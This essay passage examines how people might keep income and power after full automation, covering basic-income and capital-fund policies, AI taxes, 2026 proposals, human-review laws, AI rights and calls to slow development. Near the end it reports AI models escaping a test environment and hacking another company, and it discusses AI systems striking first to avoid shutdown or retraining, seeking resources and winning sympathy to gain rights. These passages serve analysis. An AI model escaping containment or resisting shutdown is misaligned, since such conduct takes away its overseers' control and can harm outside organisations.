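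Growing feed for horses also took up roughly a quarter of the harvested cropland in the United States in 1915. Farmers who replaced their horses with tractors could use that land to grow crops to sell.

The number of horses and mules fell by about 4.7 percent a year between 1915 and 1960. Many were slaughtered, but a population can shrink almost that fast if owners simply stop breeding their animals. If horses live for about 20 years, roughly one in twenty dies each year. Unlike horses, people decide for themselves whether to have children, and a person whose work was worthless could still raise a family on income from another source.

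The usual reply to Leontief is that horses owned nothing and could not vote. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made this argument in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), and Moravec made a similar point in 1993. He wrote that a firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but under present law its owners remain unless they sell. Horses would likewise have profited from tractors if they had owned a share of their farms.

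This is a good reply for people who own assets. But for someone with no savings and no income apart from wages, the vote is the only thing that makes her economic position different from a horse's. The horse was better off in one way, because its owner had a reason to feed it while it could work.

### Animals that people keep

The number of American horses has partly recovered since the 1960s. The American Horse Council, an industry group, put it at 9.2 million in 2005 and 6.7 million in 2023. These totals are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, which counted only animals on farms. People keep most of today's horses for riding, racing or company, and almost nobody needs them. Many live better than the horses that pulled carts through cities in 1900.

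So an animal can lose its economic purpose and still do well, as long as someone with money likes having it around. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a review of a later book by Moravec, mentions his suggestion that robots might come to treat people like animals in a nature preserve or like pets. The history of horses makes this slightly less alarming for the people who are kept. But there are only about a quarter as many horses as at their peak, and owners choose how many foals are born. Owners can also sell or abandon a horse when they run short of money.

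Chickens have had the opposite experience. People kill more than 70 billion of them a year for food, and far more chickens than people are alive at any moment, which makes the chicken the most successful bird in history by numbers. But a typical meat chicken lives for about six weeks, usually in a crowded shed, and breeders have made it grow so fast that its legs may barely support it. People need chickens much more than they need riding horses, but treat them much worse. Chickens are like the serfs in the opening table, but with even less protection, since serfs could run away or revolt.

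How each animal fared depended mostly on what people wanted from it. A healthy horse is more pleasant to ride, so its owner has a reason to look after it. A chicken farmer is paid by weight, and a suffering chicken can weigh as much as a happy one, so the farmer has less reason to look after its welfare. If AI systems kept people for some purpose, people's welfare would depend heavily on whether that purpose required them to live well.

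People have also changed the nature of the animals they keep, by breeding dogs to obey and chickens for meat. Joy was troubled by a passage suggesting that a kindly elite might one day alter people, biologically or psychologically, so that they no longer minded their lack of power. In the passage, these people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals. Joy then learned that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. He condemned the murders but thought that the passage needed an answer. It describes an extreme form of the problem with AI companions that reshape what people want. Even if the altered people were content, that would not show that their ancestors would have agreed to the change.

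### Whether people are in a better position

People are designing AI, which may be their largest advantage over the horses that tractors replaced and the sloths that human hunters killed. Moravec argues that enslaving a person takes force and constant vigilance because people inherit needs of their own, whereas engineers could build a robot that enjoyed serving. He cites the workers in insect colonies as a similar case in nature. *The selfish machine* likewise warns against assuming that AI will have the selfishness that natural selection tends to produce.

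This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes that AI would want to dominate us because apes would, but it doesn't answer the example of the large mammals. Farmers cleared forests to grow wheat, and an AI that faithfully served a mining company might clear a town for the ore beneath it. Engineers also train modern AI systems on examples instead of writing their motives line by line, so they can't be sure what motives the systems end up with. And competition among AI systems, or among the states that use them, could favour designs that try to acquire the most resources.

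People also start out owning nearly everything, whereas no wild animal has ever had a claim to land that people had to buy out before building. People might not keep their property, but it would at least give them something to bargain with at the beginning.

Humans alone decide what legal protection gorillas get. People, unlike gorillas, write their own laws, and Moravec relies heavily on this. He expects voters to tax robot companies to fund everyone's retirement, and to deny robots the vote. He would build the law into each company's software, add clauses requiring companies to act together against any that broke it, and split up those that grew too large. Anyone who wanted to become a superhuman machine would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave the Earth.

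But Moravec also expects companies to model human psychology so accurately that they could steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers". A company that could do this could also steer voters. He treats the vote as one of the few advantages people would keep, but he doesn't explain how it would protect them if robots could influence how people voted.

Unlike horses, which could not foresee the tractor, people have been writing about their own replacement for decades, which gives them a chance to prepare. But foresight can achieve little when rivals are competing for the same thing, as the history of whaling shows. The whaling nations knew by the 1930s that they were killing too many whales, and in 1946 they agreed to set up a commission to limit the catch, but they kept hunting blue whales in the Southern Ocean until fewer than 1 percent were left. A ban on commercial whaling took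 effect only in the 1980s, after most of these countries had lost interest in the industry. Whalers risked only their profits, and people would have more reason to act if their own lives were at stake, but competition between rivals would still be an obstacle to agreement.

They might also have too little time. Joy reports that the computer scientist Danny Hillis was calm about people merging with robots because the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. But people can get used to a harmful change, as hunters must have when they killed slightly too many sloths each year and sloths became scarcer. It is also unclear whether the change would be gradual. Fernhout wrote in about 1992 that machines might take 5,000 to 500,000 years to reach the point he was worried about. When he published the essay in 2008, he thought people would face these questions within fifty years,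 or perhaps twenty.

People have a better chance than the moa did because law can change much faster than a species can evolve, though legal change can still be slow. Britain took 96 years, from 1832 to 1928, to extend the vote from a small minority of men to all adults on equal terms, while American farms replaced nearly nine tenths of their horses and mules in 45 years.

The history of other species suggests that a more capable newcomer can ruin the creatures around it without hating or even noticing them, if it wants the same land and they can't stop it. Any protection for the weaker creatures must therefore come from something other than the newcomer's lack of malice.

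We can't tell from other species how likely people are to survive. In the end-Permian extinction 20 percent of species survived, in the end-Cretaceous 32 percent did, and roughly 80 percent of Africa's large mammal genera survived people. Biology offers no reason to choose one of these figures over the others. The examples are also a biased sample, because writers pick the ones that suit their argument, such as the moa for a warning or the hydra for comfort. None of these species designed its rival, owned the land beforehand or passed laws about what the newcomer could do. If those advantages work for people, all three figures are too pessimistic, but no other species has been able to try them, so we have no evidence from biology about whether they work.

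## Policies that share out the income

People could vote themselves a share of the income that machines produce, and most proposals for life after full automation include a law that does this. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Universal basic capital (UBC) instead gives everyone a share of capital, or a right to its income. One way to provide UBC is a public wealth fund, in which the government owns shares on citizens' behalf and pays them dividends. Some public funds spend their returns on public services instead.

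### A payment or a share

Suppose an automated economy produces 1,000 a year, capital earns 90 percent of that, and a public fund owns a fifth of the capital on behalf of 100 people. The fund earns 180, or 1.8 for each person. A government could pay everyone the same 1.8 as UBI by taxing capital income at 20 percent, but the two payments would differ once the economy grew.

| | Output of 1,000 | Output of 10,000 |
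|---|---|---|
| Fund with a fifth of the capital | 1.8 each, 18% of output | 18 each, 18% of output |
| UBI fixed at 1.8 | 1.8 each, 18% of output | 1.8 each, 1.8% of output |

People on the fixed UBI could still buy as much bread as before, but richer people would outbid them for the land. Growiec and colleagues therefore suggest linking UBI to capital income, so that it would also rise to 18. They warn that owners of capital would lobby to make it grow more slowly. If output grew by 10 percent a year and UBI by 2 percent, UBI would fall from 18 percent of output to 2.7 percent in 25 years.

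A fund's capital grows with the economy without an annual vote, provided the fund leaves enough money invested. If other owners put a third of their earnings into new machines, the fund has to do the same to keep its one-fifth share. It could then pay each person 1.2 at first and 12 after the economy had grown.

Taxing capital income at 100 percent would produce the same equal incomes as a fund that owned everything. But under the tax, a few owners would still control the machines and would have an incentive to hide them, move them abroad or understate the income from them. Growiec and colleagues prefer UBC partly for this reason.

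### Who pays for a basic income

UBI by itself adds the same amount to everyone's income, which reduces relative inequality but leaves the absolute gaps between people unchanged. If one person has 10 and another has 90, giving each of them 10 leaves a gap of 80, but the richer person now has five times as much instead of nine times, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.40 to 0.33. Growiec and colleagues argue that UBI by itself is neutral for inequality because the gaps stay the same. That holds only for absolute inequality, but they are right that the main question is who supplies the money. If it came from a tax on wages, workers would mostly be paying for their own UBI.

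Wages would eventually be too small to pay for it anyway. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on labour income could raise, as a share of output:

s/(1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the formula gives these limits.

| Labour's share of income | Most that a labour tax could raise |
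|---|---|
| 60% | 46% of output |
| 10% | 9.5% of output |
| 1% | 1% of output |

Taxes in the United States now come to about 25 percent of GDP. If labour's share of GDP fell to 10 percent, even a 100 percent tax on wages could not fund the present government, let alone a universal basic income.

### Taxing spending or taxing capital

Korinek and Lockwood would turn first to a tax on consumption. With a 25 percent sales tax, a woman with $125 can buy goods worth $100, so the tax takes a fifth of her purchasing power whether she earned the money or inherited it. The tax doesn't discourage her from saving, because if she invests the $125 for a year at 10 percent, she can buy goods worth $110, still 10 percent more. A 40 percent tax on capital income would cut her gain to 6 percent.

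In one model of an economy without labour, a very high consumption tax, with the revenue shared out equally, would bring everyone's spending close to equality without slowing growth. Real taxes have limits, because people evade them or make things at home instead of buying them. Replacing all US taxes would take a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent, higher than any country's standard sales tax today.

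Growiec and colleagues find that a consumption tax reduces inequality less than a capital tax, because everybody spends money but only a few people own much capital. Korinek and Lockwood disagree, partly because they focus on the growth that a capital tax might prevent. Growiec and colleagues can't measure that loss because their framework deliberately leaves out how people decide how much to save. However, a consumption tax reaches wealth only when its owner spends it on himself. A billionaire who lived modestly and used his fortune to buy television stations would pay very little, so the tax could equalise living standards without reducing his power.

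Some capital income can be taxed with less risk of discouraging investment. If an investor would build a data centre for a return of 4 percent and it earns 14 percent, economists call the extra 10 points rent. In principle the government could take nearly all of the rent and the data centre would still get built. Korinek and Lockwood expect rents to become a more important source of revenue if a few companies dominate AI, but warn that rent is hard to recognise. Suppose ten start-ups each invest 100, nine lose everything, and the tenth returns 1,200. The tenth seems to have made a large excess profit, but the ten together made only 20 percent. If the government took most of the winner's profit, investors would lose money overall and have no reason to fund the next ten.

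A consumption tax stops working if AI systems, or owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing the AI's capital directly, which they compare to deciding how much to harvest from a growing forest. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 percent of the capital each year. Korinek and Lockwood think it more realistic that people are less willing to wait, and in one of their examples this raises the rate to 11 percent.

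Suppose capital would grow by 20 percent a year without a tax. With an annual tax of 4 percent on the capital, it would grow by about 15 percent a year, and with a tax of 11 percent, by about 7 percent. The higher tax would give people almost three times as much in the first year, but from year 15 the lower tax would give them more each year. These results hold only if a government can collect taxes from machines that own the whole economy.

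Existing corporate taxes could be a starting point for a harvest tax, but they would need a large change. They let companies deduct depreciation and interest, which roughly exempts the ordinary return on capital, and a harvest tax would have to tax that return.

### Compute, robots and land

Taxes on compute and robots are taxes on particular kinds of capital. Growiec and colleagues favour them because they expect this hardware to earn nearly all income once AI can do all the thinking. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for the later stage, because taxing machines while people still consume most of the machines' output would mean fewer machines and less to share. A tax on robots alone would also need a definition of a robot, and companies would design machines that fell just outside it.

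A government could charge companies before they build the machines. Growiec and colleagues discuss *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and others in which countries cap production of robots and compute, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". Economically, this resembles a capital tax that funds UBI. It would be harder to evade because companies would have to pay before building a factory that they could hide, but it depends on countries agreeing to the cap.

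Land can't move abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. But natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, so even a tax that took all of it would pay for only a fraction of today's government spending. A land tax would raise more if rents rose, which is when people would need the money. In the earlier example, ten people each earned 50 and needed a plot whose rent had risen to 60. If the government taxed away the rent on all ten plots and shared it equally, each person would receive 60, enough to cover the rent, and keep their whole wage. In practice, assessors would have to separate the value of the land from that of the buildings on it.

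Electricity is also easy to tax, since meters already measure it. But chips keep getting more efficient, so revenue might grow more slowly than the AI economy.

### Why a token tax might fade

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and AI companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. Its main attraction is that it raises money where people use AI, even if the servers are in another country. To stop companies from under-reporting, Irwin and colleagues suggest that auditors first verify token counts from outside and later inspect the companies' systems.

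Growiec and colleagues expect such a tax to become nearly useless. A company can copy AI software onto as many chips as it has, but somebody has to build each chip and robot. Hardware therefore becomes the scarce input, and its owners receive most of the income. Suppose hardware and software each earn half of an output of 100, each is paid its marginal product, and the elasticity of substitution between them is constant at 0.5. If hardware then doubles while software grows twentyfold, output rises to about 364, but software's income falls from 50 to about 33 while hardware's rises from 50 to about 331.

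| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 364 |
| Income from hardware | 50 | 331 |
| Income from software | 50 | 33 |
| Revenue from a 20% tax on hardware income | 10 | 66 |
| Revenue from a 20% tax on software income | 10 | 7 |

The software does twenty times as much work and earns less, because an extra copy is worth so little.

This result assumes that AI companies compete. Suppose a data centre could earn 100 a day by running the best model and 80 by running a free one. The best model's owner could charge up to 20 a day, however many copies existed, as long as that gap remained. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power out of their framework, although they say that AI software tends towards natural monopoly. If one company kept its lead, software would keep a substantial share of income and a token tax would still have something to tax. The share would shrink, as Growiec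 and colleagues predict, if rivals caught up.

Lasting market power would justify taxing the monopolist's profits more than taxing its tokens, though. If a company sells tokens for $10 that cost $1 to produce, the government could take most of the $9 profit and the company would still want to sell them. A surcharge on tokens would also fall on small competitors that made no such profit. A company that owned both the model and the data centres could reduce the surcharge by setting a low price for tokens and a high one for renting its computers. Growiec and colleagues suspect that the price of AI services is easier to manipulate in this way than the return on hardware.

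Korinek and Lockwood see a use for token taxes before AI absorbs most output, but only on AI services that households buy. A tax on a family's AI tutor works like any other sales tax, while a tax on a bakery's AI bookkeeper makes bread more expensive to produce.

### What basic-income trials found

No country has adopted universal basic income (UBI) permanently, according to Growiec and colleagues. They report that trials have generally found little reduction in work and some improvement in well-being and financial security. In three of the better-known trials, recipients were chosen at random.

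| Trial | Payment | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–18 | €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people | About 6 more days of work in the second year | Life satisfaction of 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 without the payment |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–23 | $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes | 1 to 2 hours less a week | Less stress and distress in the first year, but not afterwards |
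| Germany, 2021–24 | €1,200 a month to just over 100 people living alone | No clear change | Higher life satisfaction |

The Finnish figures are the least certain. The government changed the rules for other unemployed people during the second year, and fewer than a third of recipients answered the survey. The small fall in working hours in the American trial is more convincing because the trial had a comparison group of 2,000 people who received $50 a month.

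These results are useful to a government considering UBI now, but they are weak evidence about an economy that doesn't need workers. Everyone in the trials knew the money would stop after two or three years, so giving up a career would have been reckless. Like lottery winners, they could also still look for a job. And a payment to everybody might push up rents across a country if the supply of land was fixed, but trials with a few thousand recipients are too small to show this.

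Researchers ran the trials mostly to learn whether people would stop working. After full automation, their stopping would hardly affect output, and the important questions would be whether the payments continued and whether people could live well on them for a lifetime.

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska has a more permanent program. Its voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income, and since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states and found no overall fall in employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. The dividend is far too small to live on, so their findings are further evidence about modest payments to people who can find work.

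The political history of Alaska's dividend is more relevant. The first dividend and the 2025 dividend were both $1,000, but the 2025 one bought less than a third as much, although the fund by then held more than $80 billion. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help cover a budget deficit, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that politicians could decide how much to pay. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. Growiec and colleagues are right that a fund's capital can keep up with the economy without a new law, but Alaska's experience suggests that people may still have to defend the payments every year.

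Norway's much larger fund pays nothing directly to individuals. The government spends part of it through the ordinary budget and aims to limit this to about 3 percent a year, the return it expects after inflation. The fund holds more than $300,000 per person, so this comes to about $9,000 per person a year in public services or lower taxes. A Norwegian can't sell her share or spend it badly, but she has no claim to a payment of her own if parliament uses the money for something she doesn't want.

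Both governments had an advantage because they could claim a large share of the oil income from the beginning. Private shareholders already own most of the AI industry, so a government would have to buy their shares, tax them or persuade them to give some away.

### Capital that moves and countries without AI companies

A data centre can serve American customers from another country. If an investment earns 10 percent and one government taxes that income at 40 percent while its neighbour charges 10 percent, the owner earns 6 percent after tax in the first country and 9 percent in the second. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens to flourish unless governments cooperate. They mention a partial answer from M. B. Garman's UBC proposal, which would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country. A company could not then reduce its contribution by moving its computers, although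 it could still stop selling there.

A one-time levy on existing shares can't discourage anyone from building what already exists, but Korinek and Lockwood point out that investors may see it as expropriation. They may then build less because they expect another levy.

Countries that own little of the AI industry have a harder problem. Suppose such a country produces 1,000, capital earns 900 of it, and foreigners own nine tenths of the capital. Its people are left with 90 from capital and 100 from wages. Growiec and colleagues note that foreign ownership might make incomes at home more equal, because there would be less capital income to divide unequally. In their equations, it makes no difference to the country's people whether the remaining 810 goes to foreigners or to autonomous AI.

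A token tax would let such a country tax foreign AI companies' sales. But if the companies raised their prices to cover the tax, the country's own people would pay it. Those people could also lose their wages as AI spread, and a sales tax would raise nothing from anyone who had no money to spend. The country would have to tax the foreign owners' profits or find some other income from abroad.

Norway's fund is a useful model for countries without their own AI companies, because they too could buy shares in companies elsewhere. The fund invests only abroad and owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. But Norway could afford this because it had oil, and a country that struggles to pay its teachers can't save on that scale. Such countries would depend on richer ones to share their income. Growiec and colleagues cite the historian Yuval Noah Harari's argument that full automation would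 require a global UBI. Voters and owners in the countries with the AI companies would then have to support billions of people who had no vote there.

### Recipients who sell their shares

In 1992 the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little, and within a few years a small group of businessmen owned much of Russian industry. UBC could fail in the same way. Someone with an urgent debt might sell a share that pays 1.8 a year at a price of 20, and then miss out when it later pays 18 a year.

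Growiec and colleagues conclude that nobody should be able to transfer UBC holdings or accumulate other people's. The law would also have to block disguised sales, such as a loan that the borrower repays with all his future dividends. These restrictions would prevent a woman who needs an expensive operation from selling her share to pay for it. They would also make UBC less like ownership and more like a pension, and its holder would depend on the government to keep the rules.

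### What governments and AI companies proposed in 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most ambitious American proposal in June. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, reports that his bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and that it is unlikely to become law. According to the senator's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the public would get half of each company's stock. Paying out 5 percent of the $7 trillion fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The same money would come to a little over $40 each if it were shared among everyone in the world.

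At $1,000 a year, the dividend would supplement wages but couldn't replace them. To pay $30,000, the fund would have to grow thirtyfold, which could happen if AI transformed the economy. For Korinek and Lockwood, the main attraction of public shareholdings is that they pay most when workers are most likely to have lost their income. But the payout rule would slowly reduce the public's share. If the companies returned 10 percent a year, and the fund paid out 5 percent of its holdings while private owners withdrew 3 percent of theirs, the fund's share would fall from 50 to 28 percent over 50 years.

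Sanders also says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses instead of the government. The government would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But a fund that owned half of a company would bear half of any fall in the company's value, and people would get smaller dividends.

The one-time tax would also apply to new companies as they reached the sales threshold, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*. Founders would know from the start that success would mean giving up half of the shares, and a company with sales of $199 million would have good reason to stay below the threshold or leave the country. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad.

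The Trump administration has considered public ownership too. *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the president planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies, though there was no legal mechanism for doing so. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, they include a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance the fund. It also suggested higher taxes on the capital gains of the richest, on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour.

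TRT Haber's *OpenAI’dan ABD hükümetine yüzde 5 hisse teklifi*, citing the Financial Times, reports that by July OpenAI wanted the largest AI developers to give 5 percent of their shares to a fund like Alaska's. Talks were at an early stage, Congress might have to approve a deal, and it was unclear whether Anthropic, Google or Meta would agree. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the possible donation at 1 to 5 percent.

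At a valuation of $850 billion, 5 percent of OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $6 a year. If every company covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent instead of 50, the payment would be about $100. Companies would find the smaller stake easier to accept, and it would do less to drive them abroad, but it would leave 95 percent of the gains with the companies' current owners.

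### What the money would leave unchanged

A dividend could help people take part in the economy indirectly. In the earlier town of 1,000 people, the 990 without land or machines could use it to employ one another instead of depending on ten rich customers. But they would still have to want each other's services, and a dividend wouldn't make a pianist's neighbours prefer her playing to a machine's.

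Shares can carry votes as well as dividends, so a public fund could give people some influence over AI companies. Sanders's bill would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harmed the public. Seven commissioners would cast those votes, though. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. A citizen who disliked a company's actions could complain to her senator, as she can now, and her dividend would be the same whether or not anyone listened.

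## Policies that keep people in work and in control

Keeping people in work or in power takes different policies from sharing out income. The most direct is a law that reserves certain jobs or decisions for people. Some reserved roles are only ceremonial, and a job title may not show whether a role carries real power. A useful test is whether the outcome would change if the person decided differently.

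The British monarch fails this test. Bills need royal assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708, and one who refused now would probably soon lose the power to do so. An American juror passes, because a single vote against conviction can prevent it.

### Reserving decisions and jobs

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on September 30, 2026. Starting July 1, 2027, it will stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) describes it as the first such law in the United States.

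According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system must have a person corroborate the decision, using either the information behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel records. If the reviewer can't do so, the employer can't use the output. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds that he was on protected leave, the employer can't fire him because of the flag.

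That reviewer passes the test on paper. In practice, she might have 200 flags a day and two minutes for each. She may also check the software's conclusion against the same data that misled it. An employer could find out whether her role is real by planting some wrong flags among the others and counting how many she catches. The share of flags she rejects would not be enough to tell, because the software might usually be right.

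CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of only $500 per violation. If each dismissal counted as one violation, a company that fired 1,000 people without proper review would owe $500,000, perhaps less than it would cost to employ reviewers. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have let workers sue for damages. *SB 947* also lists a waiver for unions that agree to one and an exception for some defence and aircraft work.

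The law is also narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025, which also covered hiring and promotion. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, reports that Newsom thought the bill would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". The new law doesn't stop a company from dismissing people because a machine now does their work. Another new law requires only a more detailed notice for mass layoffs of that kind. The Californian reviewer therefore has some influence over unfair dismissals but can't affect how many jobs there are.

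As AI improves, real human review becomes more likely to make decisions worse. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a companion law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment. Suppose an AI diagnoses 98 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor overrules five of its diagnoses, correcting one mistake but changing four right answers to wrong ones. Only 95 patients now get the right diagnosis. If she had approved every AI diagnosis, three more patients would have been diagnosed correctly, but she would have had no influence.

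It makes more sense to reserve for people the decisions that depend on what they want, such as how much risk a patient will accept, whether a town gives up its park for a data centre, or whether a country goes to war. Better knowledge alone can't settle these. An AI might predict how the town would vote, but residents have influence only if their actual vote can override the prediction.

Governments can also reserve for people some jobs that involve no important decisions. New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, so attendants do it. Oregon largely ended a similar ban in 2023 after more than 70 years. The attendants take part in the economy but have no more influence than anyone else. Such a ban forces drivers to accept higher prices or longer waits, whereas audiences choose to pay for live bands. A government could keep millions of such jobs going in a rich automated economy,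 but the workers might come to see their wages as a basic income that they have to turn up to receive.

### Steering technology towards tools for workers

Governments could also encourage companies to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. Governments already pay for much basic research, buy equipment for schools and hospitals, and set the taxes that help determine which machines are profitable.

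Suppose a nurse takes home 75 and taxes add 25, so she costs a hospital 100. A machine that does the same work costs 90 and is almost untaxed. The hospital buys the machine, even though it uses more resources than the 75 the nurse would have worked for. Taxing both equally would save her job and give developers a larger market for tools she could use. Restrepo, Daron Acemoglu and Andrea Manera estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25 percent or more, but equipment and software at 10 percent or less.

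Removing this bias might cost society nothing. But if the machine's price fell to 60, keeping the nurse would waste 15, and the waste would grow as machines got cheaper.

It is also hard to tell technology that helps workers from technology that replaces them. A program that suggests diagnoses can help a nurse see more patients, or let the hospital employ fewer nurses. Each time a nurse corrects the program, she may produce training data for a version that can work without her.

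Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) gives a broader reason to doubt that steering can last. His "Technological Completion Conjecture" holds that if research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that a possible technology could provide. Funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but even neglected ones eventually become easy to obtain. The conjecture is plausible for AI that replaces workers, because so many kinds of research contribute to such AI. Bostrom adds that having a capability doesn't mean using it, so steering could give people time to agree on rules for its use. Once machines can do all of a nurse's work, though, better tools can't raise her pay much, because her work would be worth only the compute it saved.

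### An AI delegate for each person

A law could entitle every adult to an AI that owed them the kind of loyalty a lawyer owes a client. The government would have to pay for the compute of people who couldn't afford it, and forbid providers to take money from anyone who wanted to influence the user. Companies and ministries would have to deal with the AI as they would with the user.

An AI delegate could easily do so much that its user was left with only a ceremonial role. Suppose it casts 1,000 votes a year on her behalf in local and national consultations. An independent auditor could pick 50 of these at random and ask the user for her own answer before showing her the delegate's. If they agreed on 45, the delegate's votes would match her answers about 90 percent of the time, give or take 8 points. The audit would also remind her that she could overrule the delegate. But it wouldn't show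 whether the delegate had already talked her into its own opinions.

A delegate has only as much leverage as its user, so it is most useful to people who already have binding votes. A ministry could have an AI summarise a million delegates' objections and then ignore the summary, but a referendum would be harder to ignore.

### What AI may own or sign

Governments could keep barring AI systems from owning property and require a person to sign every large contract. This would preserve one of the main advantages people have over other species that faced a stronger rival. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how these limits might erode. Companies would give AI systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire to save time. Some systems might imitate human traits to win sympathy, and governments might then grant them rights, such as a right not to be switched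 off.

Companies could also evade the limits by hiring a signatory with no real power. If an AI runs a shipping firm and pays a retired man $1,000 a year to sign its contracts, the firm obeys the law, but he controls nothing because the firm would replace him if he refused to sign. A stricter law could make signatories personally liable for the firm's losses, which would give them a reason to read the contracts. But it would also make honest signatories expensive, and countries with looser rules would attract the firms.

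The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that refusing AI all legal rights is dangerous. If an AI's goals conflict with ours, it has reason to fear that people will switch it off or retrain it, and people have reason to fear that it will disempower them, so each side has an incentive to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, because both sides could then gain more from trade than from conflict.

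Suppose people and an AI each get 3 if both stay peaceful, 4 from attacking a peaceful rival, 1 if both attack, and 0 if attacked while staying peaceful. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If trade raises each side's gain from peace from 3 to 5, neither has a reason to attack a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, so for peace to hold, the AI would have to believe that people would respect its rights.

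This argument is strong while AI needs things that people produce. It is weaker under full automation, because AI would gain less from trading with us, while people would still occupy land and use energy that AI might want. If trade added only 0.5, the payoff from peace would be 3.5 and attacking would again be better. AI rights could also make people safer but less influential, because AI systems that kept and reinvested their earnings would own a growing share of the economy. A compromise might let them hold money and enforce contracts but bar them from owning land or media companies and from funding political campaigns.

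### Slowing development

Slowing AI down would leave more time to set up protections for people's jobs and power, though it wouldn't protect either directly. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) defines "pacing" as deliberately running the most advanced AI research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute companies use for it.

The idea gained unusual support in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories wrote that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to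 pace automated research*, they wanted the ability to slow down rather than an immediate pause, and they disagreed about the value of pacing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought it might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

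On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment. Two days later, the Atlantic Council published its experts' assessments of these commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

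At the end of the month, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) describes it as "morally binding" and says it makes companies responsible for the safety of their own AI. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and those terms do not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

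OpenAI has slowed down in practice, mostly because of its own accidents. According to Parrack, by October 30 forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed the company by weeks to months, and it had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. He suggests that a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks and so not slow the company much overall.

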